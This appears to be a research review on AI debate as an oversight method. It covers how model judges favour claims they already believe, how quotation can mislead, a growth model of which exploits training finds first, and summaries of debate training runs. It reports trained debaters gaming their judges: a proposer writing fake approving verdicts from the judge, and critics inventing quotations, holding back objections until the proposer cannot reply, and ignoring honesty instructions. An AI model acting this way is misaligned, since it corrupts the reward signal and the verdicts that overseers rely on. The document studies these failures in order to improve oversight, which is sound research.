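A proposer can choose the answer the judge already finds plausible, and a critic can attack an answer the judge already doubts. The judge then mistakes its own agreement with a claim for evidence that the argument is good.

In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models rate the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7. Some of the arguments were single sentences with no support. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6. Human raters gave both sentences a 1, since neither contains an argument. Across the models, average gaps of this kind reached 3.4 points. In 88 per cent of the inflated ratings the researchers examined, the model wrote in its reasoning that the claim lacked evidence but still gave it a high score.

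The models showed the same preference when they judged debates. Two debaters gave identically structured speeches, one for a true claim and one for a false claim. On claims involving harmful stereotypes, judges scored the true side higher, by margins ranging from 0.36 points for OLMo 3 7B to 2.22 points for Gemma 2 9B.

The judges favoured the truth by consulting what they already believed, so they will also favour a false claim that they believe. An experiment with a fictional person, Dr Soriel Anvik, separates the effect of belief from the effect of truth. Training a model on documents praising Anvik raised its persuasiveness rating for the bare sentence "Soriel Anvik is honest" from 1 to 6. Training on hostile documents instead raised its rating for "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" from 1 to 7. There was no truth about Anvik to affect the ratings, so the new beliefs must have caused the change.

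This error may therefore raise judge accuracy on easy questions. It does harm on questions where the judge's belief is wrong, which are the ones where a trainer most needs debate. On those questions, a proposer that learns to guess the judge's belief will keep earning reward for the wrong answer.

People also have beliefs that a debater could exploit, such as the belief that AI systems usually know best. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, along with answers from GPT-4. After doing their own research online, participants became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. This shows that access to outside evidence doesn't automatically correct a judge who starts out trusting the debater, although nobody in the study argued the other side, as an opponent would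 in a debate.

Models will also cater to a judge's beliefs without being trained to. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) began by finding which side each of four models favoured on 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They then told each model that the judge held the opposite view and let it choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own.

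That choice didn't help, since models won more often when they argued for the position they had originally favoured. But the judge in these debates was a different model that had been told to be objective and didn't hold the views in the description. The study therefore shows that debaters try to please a judge, but not how well this works on a judge that holds those views. Another model compared pairs of arguments and rated the ones that went against the debater's own view as higher in quality, so the lower win rate probably didn't come from obviously worse writing.

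An opponent can't copy this trick, because it has to defend the answer the judge doubts. Pointing it out doesn't seem to help much either. Zahraei and colleagues tried four sets of instructions, including one to judge the rhetoric regardless of agreement, and none removed the bias on misinformation or harmful claims. Asking for explicit reasoning sometimes made it worse. In the debate test, it increased OLMo's gap from 0.36 to 2.86 points.

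The opponent's best hope is to present evidence, but the judge may ignore it. In a fact-checking test, researchers gave models a document supporting a claim the models believed to be false. Some models mostly ignored the document, while others usually followed it. Ignoring it was right when the claim was misinformation, but a judge with a mistaken belief could dismiss a correct document in the same way.

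Having an opponent may still limit the damage from a persuasive debater. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and a smaller Qwen model judged claims about Covid and the climate. With a single adviser, their accuracy rose when the adviser was right and dropped sharply when it was wrong. With two debaters, accuracy was steadier, although GPT-4o's still depended on whether the correct side spoke first.

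### Quoting selectively

A debater can also mislead a judge without saying anything false. Suppose a story contains the sentence "Mara left the ship at noon", and a page later she sneaks back on board. A debater who wants the judge to believe Mara was away all afternoon can quote the first passage and leave out the second. The judge has good reason to trust a genuine quotation but can't see the text around it.

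Reading-comprehension debates create this situation deliberately. In the science fiction debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. The debate software marked verbatim quotations in yellow, so the judge knew that the words appeared in the story. It also listed the quotations in story order, which helped the judge see how they fitted together. The marking prevented fabricated quotations, but it couldn't show the judge what a debater had left out.

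Debaters could leave out much of a story. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, and each debater could quote at most 250 characters per turn, so one round revealed at most 1.8 per cent of the text. The researchers also chose questions that required more than a sentence or two of context, so a single quotation would rarely settle the answer.

When judges heard from a single expert, 52 per cent of their errors came from the expert keeping relevant evidence hidden or unclear. In a debate, an opponent with the same text can supply what is missing, and judges were right more often, as the previous section described. But the opponent has to be good at this. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the researchers found no difference between debate and a single expert.

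The opponent also needs a turn to reply. Judges could end the debate at any time, and each extra round slightly lowered their score. In a third of the debates they got wrong, they stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning.

Even a skilled opponent with plenty of turns can struggle to refute a claim when the evidence against it is that something is missing. If a debater quotes a passage that seems to show a character lying, the honest reply may be that nothing else in the story supports this reading, which no 250-character quotation can prove. The honest side had the same difficulty in the feature debate when it had to show that every feature equalled 1.

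Khan and colleagues (2024) later used language models on the same kind of task. According to Carro and colleagues, that study found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges reach more accurate conclusions, and that optimising the debaters to be persuasive improved the results further. This suggests that persuasive skill can help the honest side more than the dishonest one when both can quote from the same text.

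These experiments leave out the prior beliefs that judges would bring to real debates. The stories were fictional, and in 91 per cent of the human debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent. On a question about medicine or politics, a judge might distrust an accurate quotation because it contradicts what the judge already thinks, as some models did in the fact-checking test.

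### Which errors cost least

The ranking below runs from the easiest trick to the hardest. The order is an estimate based on separate studies, since no experiment has compared all of these tricks on the same judge.

| Trick | Effort | Where it works | What the opponent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding doubt | Leave out a few words | Nearly any question, with model judges | Copy it, which cancels the average effect |
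| Formatting | Add some markup | Nearly any question, with most model judges tested | Copy it at no cost |
| Length | Write more | Nearly any question, but some judges dislike it | Copy it, at the risk of burying the rebuttal |
| Agreeing with the judge | Guess what the judge believes | Questions where the judge is wrong | Present evidence, which the judge may ignore |
| Selective quotation | Find a misleading passage each time | Questions with a source that the judge can't read | Quote the missing passage, if there is one |

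Hiding doubt and adding markup are the easiest exploits because a debater can do either without understanding the question. Padding is almost as easy, but the debater has to learn whether its judge favors longer answers. Agreeing with the judge requires knowing its beliefs, though a debater built from a similar model may share many of them and guess the rest easily. Selective quotation is the hardest because the debater has to read each source and find a suitable passage.

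This order is for model judges. Hiding doubt and adding markup would probably rank lower for human judges, since the people in these small studies barely responded to them. Broad agreement between people and models doesn't guarantee that they share weaknesses. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models with human raters on 631 debate speeches and found that strong models often ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores overall. If a judge has to accept or reject a single answer, this harsher scoring could help the critic even when the ranking is sound.

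One reading of the results from Liu and colleagues is that people can also learn to discount a trick. The 30 per cent of participants who correctly named the manipulated side sided with it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent among the rest. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and someone who has just rejected a side may be more likely to call it biased. They also kept the opponent's speeches the same in every version, so no debater warned the judge about the other side's trick.

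A trick that is easy to learn may not earn reward for long. If both debaters learn to hide doubt or use markup, neither has an advantage, and the reward for doing so shrinks. The reward for agreeing with the judge doesn't shrink in this way, because only one debater can defend the answer the judge already believes. Against a frozen judge, that debater can keep winning with that answer however skilled its opponent becomes at the same trick.

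## Why training finds some winning strategies before others

Training reinforces whatever the debater has already tried and the judge has rewarded. It doesn't compare tricks and pick the easiest one, so an easy trick has an advantage mainly because an untrained debater already uses it now and then. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) similarly describe reinforcement learning in general as a process that selects patterns of thought by the behaviour they cause.

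### From one win to a habit

In a typical training step, the debater writes several responses to each question, and the algorithm makes the ones with above-average reward more likely. So a strategy must appear at least once, and win more often than the alternatives, before it can become more common.

If each training step contains 1,000 debates, a strategy that the debater uses 10 per cent of the time appears about 100 times in the first step. A strategy that it uses once in a million debates appears about once in 1,000 steps, so a run of 500 steps would probably never produce it.

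When a rare strategy does appear and win, training reinforces it strongly. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the formula for policy gradient, the standard family of algorithms for this kind of training. If a response had probability *P* and earned *A* more than average, the score behind its probability rises in proportion to (1 − *P*) × *A*. For the same *A*, one win therefore raises a very rare strategy's score about ten times as much as that of a strategy with probability 0.9. Rare strategies take longer to learn because they seldom appear.

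### A race between three strategies

A simple growth model shows how much a head start matters. In the model, a debater mixes three strategies: honest play (arguing without tricks for the answer it considers right), a cheap exploit and obfuscation. A strategy's advantage is how much more reward it earns on average than honest play. An advantage of 0.1 means ten more wins per hundred debates.

In the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory, each strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. The average cancels out when one compares a strategy with honest play. What remains is that the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the strategy's share divided by honest play's share, rise at a constant rate equal to the advantage *a*:

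log-odds at time *t* = log-odds at the start + *a* × *t*

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show that this equation is exact when training changes only the strategies' shares, not the strategies themselves, and uses the natural gradient, which adjusts each update for how strongly it changes the output probabilities. They also built small language models that answered about half the time as "Alice" and half as "Bob". When only Alice answered the training questions correctly, reinforcement learning raised Alice's share to nearly 100 per cent. So real models can behave like a mixture of strategies, at least when researchers build them that way.

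Suppose honest play starts at 0.9 and the exploit at 0.1, with an advantage of 0.1 over honest play. Obfuscation starts at one in a million but has an advantage of 0.3 over honest play. These numbers are illustrative, and the length of a time unit depends on the learning rate. Honest play starts 9 times more common than the exploit, so the exploit overtakes it after ln(9) / 0.1, or about 22 time units. Obfuscation starts 100,000 times rarer than the exploit and gains on it at a rate of 0.3 − 0.1, so it overtakes the exploit after ln(100,000) / 0.2, or about 58 units.

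| Time | Honest play | Cheap exploit | Obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% |
| 22 | 50% | 50% | 0.04% |
| 40 | 14% | 84% | 2.5% |
| 58 | 1% | 47% | 52% |
| 70 | 0.1% | 8% | 92% |

Someone who stopped this run at 40 units would see a debater that had learned one simple trick and used obfuscation in one debate in 40. If the run continued for another 30 units, obfuscation would become the debater's main strategy.

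To come first, obfuscation would have to start above roughly 1 in 800. This threshold depends on the ratio of the two advantages. If obfuscation's advantage were only 0.15, it would have to start above about 1 in 30. If honest play wins half its debates, no strategy can have an advantage above 0.5, and even with that advantage obfuscation would have to start above about 1 in 66,000. In this example, a strategy that starts at one in a million therefore cannot be the first to overtake honest play, however persuasive it is.

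### Why rare strategies may wait much longer

The growth model overstates how fast rare strategies grow. Under the ordinary policy gradient, as Barzdukas and colleagues also show, a strategy's score changes at a rate equal to its share multiplied by the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. A rare strategy appears in few samples, so it contributes little to the average update.

For a rare strategy that competes only with honest play, the share *p* then grows at a rate of about 2*ap*² instead of *ap*. The strategy overtakes honest play after roughly 1 / (2*ap*), where *p* is its starting share, so one that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long. With the numbers above, the exploit would take about 66 units of time and obfuscation about 1.7 million. Under the replicator equation, obfuscation would take only about twice as long as the exploit.

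A good strategy can also slow training's progress towards a better one. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, simulated a choice between three options with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The worst option started with a 94 per cent probability of being chosen. When the best option started at 5 per cent and the second best at 1 per cent, training came close to the best option within 100 iterations. When they swapped those two probabilities, training first moved towards the second-best option and took more than 7,000 iterations to escape it. A judge exploit could delay obfuscated arguments in the same way.

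Other algorithms may reduce the delay. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) give more weight to responses that are both surprising and better than average, and their method escaped from the same bad start much faster. But their guarantee of a fast escape assumes that the best option already has a fair part of the share that the dominant option doesn't hold. Obfuscation at one in a million, next to an exploit at 10 per cent, is far from meeting that assumption.

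The best direct measurements are in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect. Researchers asked a one-billion-parameter model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8 per cent of stories before training and in half of them after 11 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31 per cent and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16 per cent and had reached 47.7 per cent when the run ended after 100 steps.

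These results fall between the predictions of the two versions of the model. "Copper" started 25 times rarer than "forgotten" but took only four times as long, which is much closer to what the replicator equation predicts. "Tuesday" started half as common as "copper" and took more than twice as long, which fits the ordinary gradient's prediction better. But the starting rates are rough. They all match whole numbers out of 640 stories, so the rate for "Tuesday" may be based on a single story.

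Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is too rare for training to find, and that rare ones just take longer. That is plausible for the words it tested, but even "Tuesday" was about 1,600 times as common as a one-in-a-million strategy. In the replicator equation, only a strategy with a share of exactly zero stays at zero forever, but in a real run, a strategy that never appears before training ends might as well have started at zero.

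### What best-of-n can reach

Best-of-n has the same sampling problem in a simpler form. A strategy with frequency *p* takes about 1/*p* samples to appear, on average. Ten samples will usually include an exploit with a frequency of 10 per cent, while an obfuscated argument with a frequency of one in a million takes about a million samples. With 64 samples per question, the chance of seeing the obfuscated argument on any one question is about 1 in 16,000.

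Training can build on a rare success because each win makes the next one more likely. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, so a rare strategy stays rare. An experiment that replaces debate training with a few dozen samples, as Arcadia Alignment's did, can therefore reveal cheap judge exploits but would usually miss a strategy that starts out rare.

Researchers often measure optimisation by KL divergence, which expresses how far the optimised outputs have moved from the original model's. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this measure to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning. The usual formula for best-of-n is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives 1.4 for ten samples and 12.8 for a million. The second search uses 100,000 times as many samples but produces only about nine times the divergence, so a modest divergence can result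 from a very large search.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is an upper bound. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.7, however many samples one draws. Two methods with the same divergence may also have made different amounts of progress. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the outputs and to over-optimise them.

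Some evidence suggests that small amounts of optimisation favour simple tricks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Smaller models, and those with less room to move away from their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

### When one trick works on every question

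The growth model treats all debates as one repeated game, but a training run covers thousands of different questions. Hiding doubt works the same way in a debate about primes as in one about icebergs, so a win on either reinforces the habit on both. A debater can't reuse an obfuscated argument about primes in a debate about icebergs unless it learns the general method of choosing sub-claims that might be false. Until then, training has to reinforce each obfuscated argument separately on its own question, which adds to the exploit's lead.

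Whether a hack carries over from one question to the next seems to depend on the model. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found it harder than expected to produce hacking through reinforcement learning. The group suspects that the Qwen 3 models it trained don't readily generalise a tendency to hack across problems. In its supervised training experiments, GPT-OSS models generalised the tendency much more easily.

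### When the exploit already wins almost every debate

In the worked example, another strategy could win many more debates than the exploit does. Suppose instead that the exploit wins 98 per cent of debates. Even if obfuscation won every debate, it would gain on the exploit at a rate of only 0.02. Starting 100,000 times rarer, it would need about 576 time units to overtake the exploit instead of 58.

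An exploit reached this kind of ceiling in Kenton and colleagues' early runs without a word limit. The critic's responses grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every question by exploiting the judge's preference for length. A critic in that position has almost nothing to gain from a subtler argument. The proposer also learns little, because it gets almost no reward whatever it writes.

Saturation can also slow a first exploit when honest play has already raised the reward. In a run without a critic, Kenton and colleagues told a proposer to give a weak judge wrong answers. The proposer first learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and only later learned to hack the judge. The hacking developed more slowly than in the ordinary run, and the researchers suspected this was because rewards were already high.

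Some algorithms weaken this effect by dividing each response's advantage by the spread of rewards among responses to the same question. This magnifies small differences, but it also magnifies the judge's random errors. If every response wins by the same margin, there is no difference to magnify. A patch that stops the exploit would let training favor better strategies again.

### Why obfuscated arguments might start out common

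All of this assumes that obfuscated arguments start out very rare. People had to construct them with care, but a debater can also produce one through an honest mistake that nobody finds.

Stronger models write long arguments by default, and long arguments have more steps that can be wrong. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, 63 per cent of 100-step arguments contain at least one error. If 1 in 100 of the arguments with errors reaches a false conclusion as a result, and both the critic and the judge miss a third of these, obfuscation starts at a rate of about 1 in 470, above the threshold of 1 in 800. Making such a mistake takes no extra effort, whereas the debater has to check its work to produce a correct argument.

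Training may also make arguments longer. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied models that usually guessed the answer to a problem and occasionally worked it out step by step. The guesses were right half the time and the long solutions every time. In their simplest setting, each round of reinforcement learning doubled the odds of a long solution. A model that began with one long solution per million answers would therefore give them half the time after about 20 rounds, provided each round drew enough samples to include some long solutions. If longer arguments also win more debates, both long arguments and the mistakes in them could soon become common with training.

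This is a good reason to doubt the figure of one in a million, but it doesn't show that obfuscation would spread early. An accidental mistake spreads only if it earns more reward than the alternatives. On a question the debater can answer correctly, a sound argument wins at least as often as one with a hidden flaw, so the flawed argument may persist, but reward won't make it more common. Flawed arguments have an advantage on questions the debater can't answer, where a long wrong argument may win and admitting that it doesn't know would lose.

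An experiment on code suggests that accidental successes may spread less during training than a reusable trick. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on coding problems whose prompts showed some of the tests. Before training, the models fairly often wrote wrong programs that happened to pass those tests. They much more rarely typed the expected outputs into the program, but this behaviour came to dominate. A likely explanation is that typing in outputs works on many problems, while each accidental success works on only one. By the same reasoning, accidental obfuscation would become a serious competitor to cheap judge exploits once the debater learned something general from it, such as that it loses no reward by adding steps and checking less.

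### What a prediction would require

To predict which strategy a real run will find first, researchers would need to know how often the untrained debater uses each strategy on each question, under the run's own prompts and length limits. Measuring a strategy that appears in one debate in a million would take millions of debates. Researchers would also need questions with known answers to recognise obfuscated arguments.

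Methods for estimating rare behaviour with fewer samples aren't accurate yet. In a separate project, EleutherAI steered a model towards exploits and then corrected mathematically for the steering, a technique called importance sampling. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude. An error that large could put the estimated rate of obfuscation below the 1 in 800 threshold when the true rate is above it.

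Researchers would also need to keep measuring each strategy's win rate, since a trick such as hiding doubt loses its advantage once both debaters use it. The value of honest play changes too. When Prime Intellect added task requirements to its experiment, the secret word spread to half of the responses in 38 steps if the task was almost impossible, and in 77 steps if the model could steadily improve at it. Questions that are far too hard for the debaters may therefore speed up judge hacking.

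Even an accurate measure of how often a model hacks before training isn't enough to predict how soon hacking will become common. Across 325 training runs, Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacked more often before training could take longer to reach the point where half its responses were hacks. Models tended to reach that point sooner when training used more responses per question or put easy problems first. The learning rate also affected the timing, and repeated runs with identical settings gave different results.

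Their simulator accounts for these factors. It tracks the probability of a correct solution, a hack or another failure on each problem, and estimates how reward on one problem changes behaviour on the others. After learning from ten runs of a small model, it predicted the typical time of takeover in a larger model to within about 11 per cent. Estimates from five real runs of the larger model were off by about 24 per cent.

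A similar simulator for debate would have to count simple judge exploits and obfuscated arguments separately, and model two debaters whose rewards depend on each other. It would also need example runs in which obfuscated arguments spread, because runs without them provide no data on how quickly they spread.

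## What debaters learned in reinforcement learning runs

Nobody knows how often untrained debaters use each strategy, so we can't use the growth model to determine which failure comes first. Training runs provide more direct evidence. Several teams have trained debaters on questions with known answers and studied what the debaters wrote. In most of these runs, the debaters learned to exploit the judge. No team reported an obfuscated argument, but such arguments had few chances to succeed in these runs, and nobody tested for them.

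### The Google DeepMind runs

The most detailed evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to debate contest mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge solved 66.7 per cent of the held-out problems on its own. The debater started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so a weaker model was judging a stronger one for most of the run. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the effects of training, except in one comparison run.

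The runs compared debates of one turn (a solution alone), two turns (adding a critique) and three turns (adding a rebuttal). In all three, the judge decided whether the proposer's final answer was correct, regardless of the reasoning behind it.

Critiques and rebuttals had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The prompt stated the limit, and a debater that exceeded it lost reward in proportion to the excess. The limit didn't cover the proposed solution or either debater's private reasoning.

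To measure how much a single turn contributed to the verdict, the researchers picked one turn at random and generated the turns before it once. They then sampled several versions of the chosen turn, continued the debate from each, and adjusted the model according to the rewards. In a two-turn debate, about half of each batch therefore trained the proposer and half the critic. The researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter of its value in the one-turn runs to keep training stable with two players, so debate took longer to reach its best accuracy.

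Proposal accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic and 72.6 per cent without one. A run that used the true answers as its reward peaked at 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap. These figures come from four debate runs, three runs without a critic and only one run with true answers. The researchers calculated a 99.9 per cent probability that debate had the higher peak, which they acknowledge is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

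The larger difference came after the peak. Accuracy stayed close to its peak for many more steps with a critic. Without one, it fell while reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. A trainer who doesn't know the answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so this stability probably matters more than the extra two percentage points.

### Writing the judge's verdict for it

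Without a critic, the proposer learned to add comments in which the judge, or an imaginary critic, approved of its solution. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its outputs contained such impersonation, and by 60 per cent almost all did. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and declared some problems flawed.

One published transcript concerns a secretary who receives nine letters during the day, in numerical order. Each new letter goes on top of the pile, and the secretary always types the top one. If the secretary typed letter 8 before lunch, how many typing orders are possible after lunch? The proposer answered 128, reasoning that each of letters 1 to 7 may or may not be left in the pile and assuming that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive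 later in the afternoon, and allowing for these cases gives 704.

After its solution, the proposer added a long passage saying that the critic found no flaws, the judge followed every step, and the whole thing was an "Easy win". The judge accepted the answer. Its explanation described letter 9 as coming last, the opposite of what the proposer had written, and did not mention the contradiction.

A critic could have exposed the flaw in one sentence, so this wasn't an obfuscated argument. The proposer also needed no unusual information about its judge. The proposer's prompt mentioned a judge and an opponent named Bob who would scrutinise the solution, which may be why it simulated their reactions so readily.

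The judge's visible responses also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial. Since the judge was frozen, this change must have come from the solutions it was reading.

Two other attempts to prevent hacking without using a critic failed. In one, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the better one, but the proposer learned to exploit this judge even faster. In the other, the proposer had to write its solution as short numbered steps to make errors easier to find, but accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster.

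### What the critic learned

With a critic present, the proposer no longer impersonated the judge late in training, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic developed two main tactics. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing, and it complained about ambiguities in the question, such as whether a number had to be real.

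These complaints rarely won a majority of the judge's votes, but training can still reinforce them because the critic is rewarded for each vote it wins. If a correct solution would otherwise receive all eight votes, a complaint that changes one vote raises the critic's reward from 0 to 0.125.

The same incentive overrode the critic's instructions. In one prompt, the researchers called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions and attack only errors that changed the answer. In the other, they told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. The researchers saw the same nitpicking under both prompts.

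In one debate with a 100-word limit, the critic raised the kind of objection that debate is supposed to produce. The problem asked for the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. The proposer answered about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. The critic objected that the proposer's value came from a bound that no three positive numbers can reach, and the judge checked the point, agreed and rejected the answer. In another debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution to a logarithm problem contradicted itself, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

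These results depended on the word limit. Without it, the critic won almost every debate just by writing more. Kenton and colleagues report in the post accompanying the paper that proposal accuracy then collapsed. They think the critic has a built-in advantage because it can adapt its attack to the solution, while the solution has to withstand any attack the critic chooses.

Even with the word limit, the critic used bold text and capital letters and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. At 150 words it occasionally dominated the debate, though accuracy held steady. The judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language and a warning that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models, debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the debaters. They also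 note that a short limit may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

Training the critic also seems to have mattered. In preliminary experiments, accuracy with a critic that didn't learn alongside the proposer was about the same as with no critic, or lower. In best-of-n experiments, however, optimising the critic added little.

### A weaker judge and an extra turn

In another set of runs, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The judge was then unlikely to solve the problems itself, so it had to rely more on the debate.

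The critic regularly responded by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question, adding bold text and capitals for emphasis. Its valid objections were nearly always about copying mistakes. The invented quotations are surprising because the judge had the full solution and only had to check whether the words were there.

Adding a rebuttal helped when the judge was weakened. Verdicts stayed closest to the truth in three-turn debates, then in two-turn debates, then for solutions without a critic, and proposal accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the ordinary judge did with a critique alone. The ordinary judge gained nothing from a rebuttal in preliminary experiments, apparently because its verdicts were already staying accurate without one.

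It isn't clear why the rebuttal helped. The proposer could use the extra turn to deny an invented quotation, but it also learned to use capitals and bold text and to accuse the critic. Still, the judge focused more on the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal. Perhaps the two sides' emphasis partly cancelled out, as expressions of doubt did in the tests on untrained judges.

The extra turn didn't stop the judge from deteriorating. Its verdicts started out less reliable than the ordinary judge's in two-turn debates, and their reliability fell at a similar rate. The researchers suspect that the rate of decline affects accuracy more than the starting reliability, although a less reliable judge does slow learning.

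### A critic that knows the answer is wrong

In the main runs, the critic's reward stopped rising early. To find out whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train a critic on solutions from a fixed model. In one version, the critic earned reward for correctly stating whether each solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well.

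In the other version, the critic earned reward when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions and attack incorrect ones. Its reward rose only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its initial assessment too rarely.

A third explanation is that the critic could tell an answer was wrong but couldn't find the flaw in the argument. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument is in the same position. This seems less likely than the stubborn judge explanation on contest problems, because a critic that can't find the flaw can often offer a short solution instead. Showing the judge the true flaw in each wrong solution would help distinguish the explanations. The researchers didn't do this, and they didn't study the transcripts from these runs in detail.

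### Proposals that improved while the judge got worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with the concurrent run mentioned earlier, in which judge hacking worsened during debate training. Another team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct on the harder questions in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Some debates had only a proposal and a critique, while others added a rebuttal and a final response from the critic. Each message could be up to 768 tokens (roughly 550 words).

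Proposal accuracy rose throughout. With the Llama judge, training with either debate format did better than training a proposer without a critic and worse than training on the true answers. But judge accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps of the four-turn run, mainly because the judge increasingly rejected correct answers.

The researchers found two strategies in the transcripts. In one, which they call a spurious critique, the critic used harsh, emotive language and repeatedly called every proposal incomplete or inadequate, whether or not it was correct. In the four-turn format, the critic also learned to back-stab. It agreed with the proposal in its first critique, so the proposer had nothing to rebut, and then declared the answer incorrect in its final message, when the proposer could no longer reply.

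The rules encouraged both strategies. The critic earned reward only when the judge rejected the proposal, and it always spoke last. With the Qwen model itself as the judge, the same problem developed more slowly and was less severe. This judge could tell correct answers from incorrect ones almost perfectly at the start of training. The training methods ended up with similar proposal accuracy.

These results are tentative because the published curves come from a single random seed. The team had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the version without a critic, and it hadn't yet compared the trained critic with a fixed one. The debaters' prompts also included a note about seeking the truth, but the team hadn't tested its effect.

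Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, and they think this is why the team limited the length of the model's reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to reason within 768 tokens rather than from getting better at mathematics.

The two teams' results partly agree. In both, a critic with the last word learned to exaggerate, and a weaker judge was easier to mislead. Kenton and colleagues got a more stable result with a stronger judge and much shorter critiques. No experiment has varied the two separately, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

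### Debaters with assigned answers

Debaters behaved much better in an earlier experiment. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one. Each gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech that could respond to it.

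The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts, partly to make its stated confidence match its accuracy. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone persuader 72 per cent of the time, although such persuaders were right only half the time.

The researchers then had the model debate copies of itself. At each turn they sampled two speeches for the same side and estimated how confident the judge would be in that side at the end of the debate. They then used direct preference optimisation to make the model more likely to produce the speech with the higher estimate.

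In a tournament between versions of the model, its win rate rose from 31 per cent before this training to 67 per cent after it. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points on 433 questions. The trained debaters also quoted 96 per cent more words from the stories, which probably gave the judge more evidence.

Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent had no such benefit. The model became more convincing without making the judge more accurate. It also repeated itself, with 98 per cent of the quoted material in its second speech already used in its first.

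To check whether the models had learned tricks specific to their judge, the researchers also tested them with an untrained GPT-4o as judge. The debating models that did better with the original judge also did better with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For the lone persuaders the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that some of what they had learned worked mainly on the judge they had trained against.

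The debates hardly tested whether an opponent can expose a flaw. Judges were right 77 per cent of the time after reading debates, and 75 per cent of the time after reading speeches for both sides by persuaders who had never seen each other's arguments. Judges were also about as accurate when each debater gave only one speech, which left no room for rebuttals, as they were with full debates. So the improvement seems to have come mostly from seeing evidence for both answers, not from the debaters' replies.

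Several differences could explain why these debaters didn't start shouting. Both had the same role and could copy each other's style. Neither had the last word, because each wrote its second speech before seeing the opponent's second speech. Training also penalised moving too far from the starting model and used only two rounds of data, with 7,512 pairs of speeches in each. The experiment can't show whether debate training makes a model choose better answers, because the researchers assigned them.

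### Whether these runs could have produced obfuscated arguments

The table compares the tactics that spread in each run with the opportunities for obfuscation.

| Run | What spread | Opportunity for obfuscation |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, no critic | Impersonating the judge | Unlimited solutions, but simpler tricks already won |
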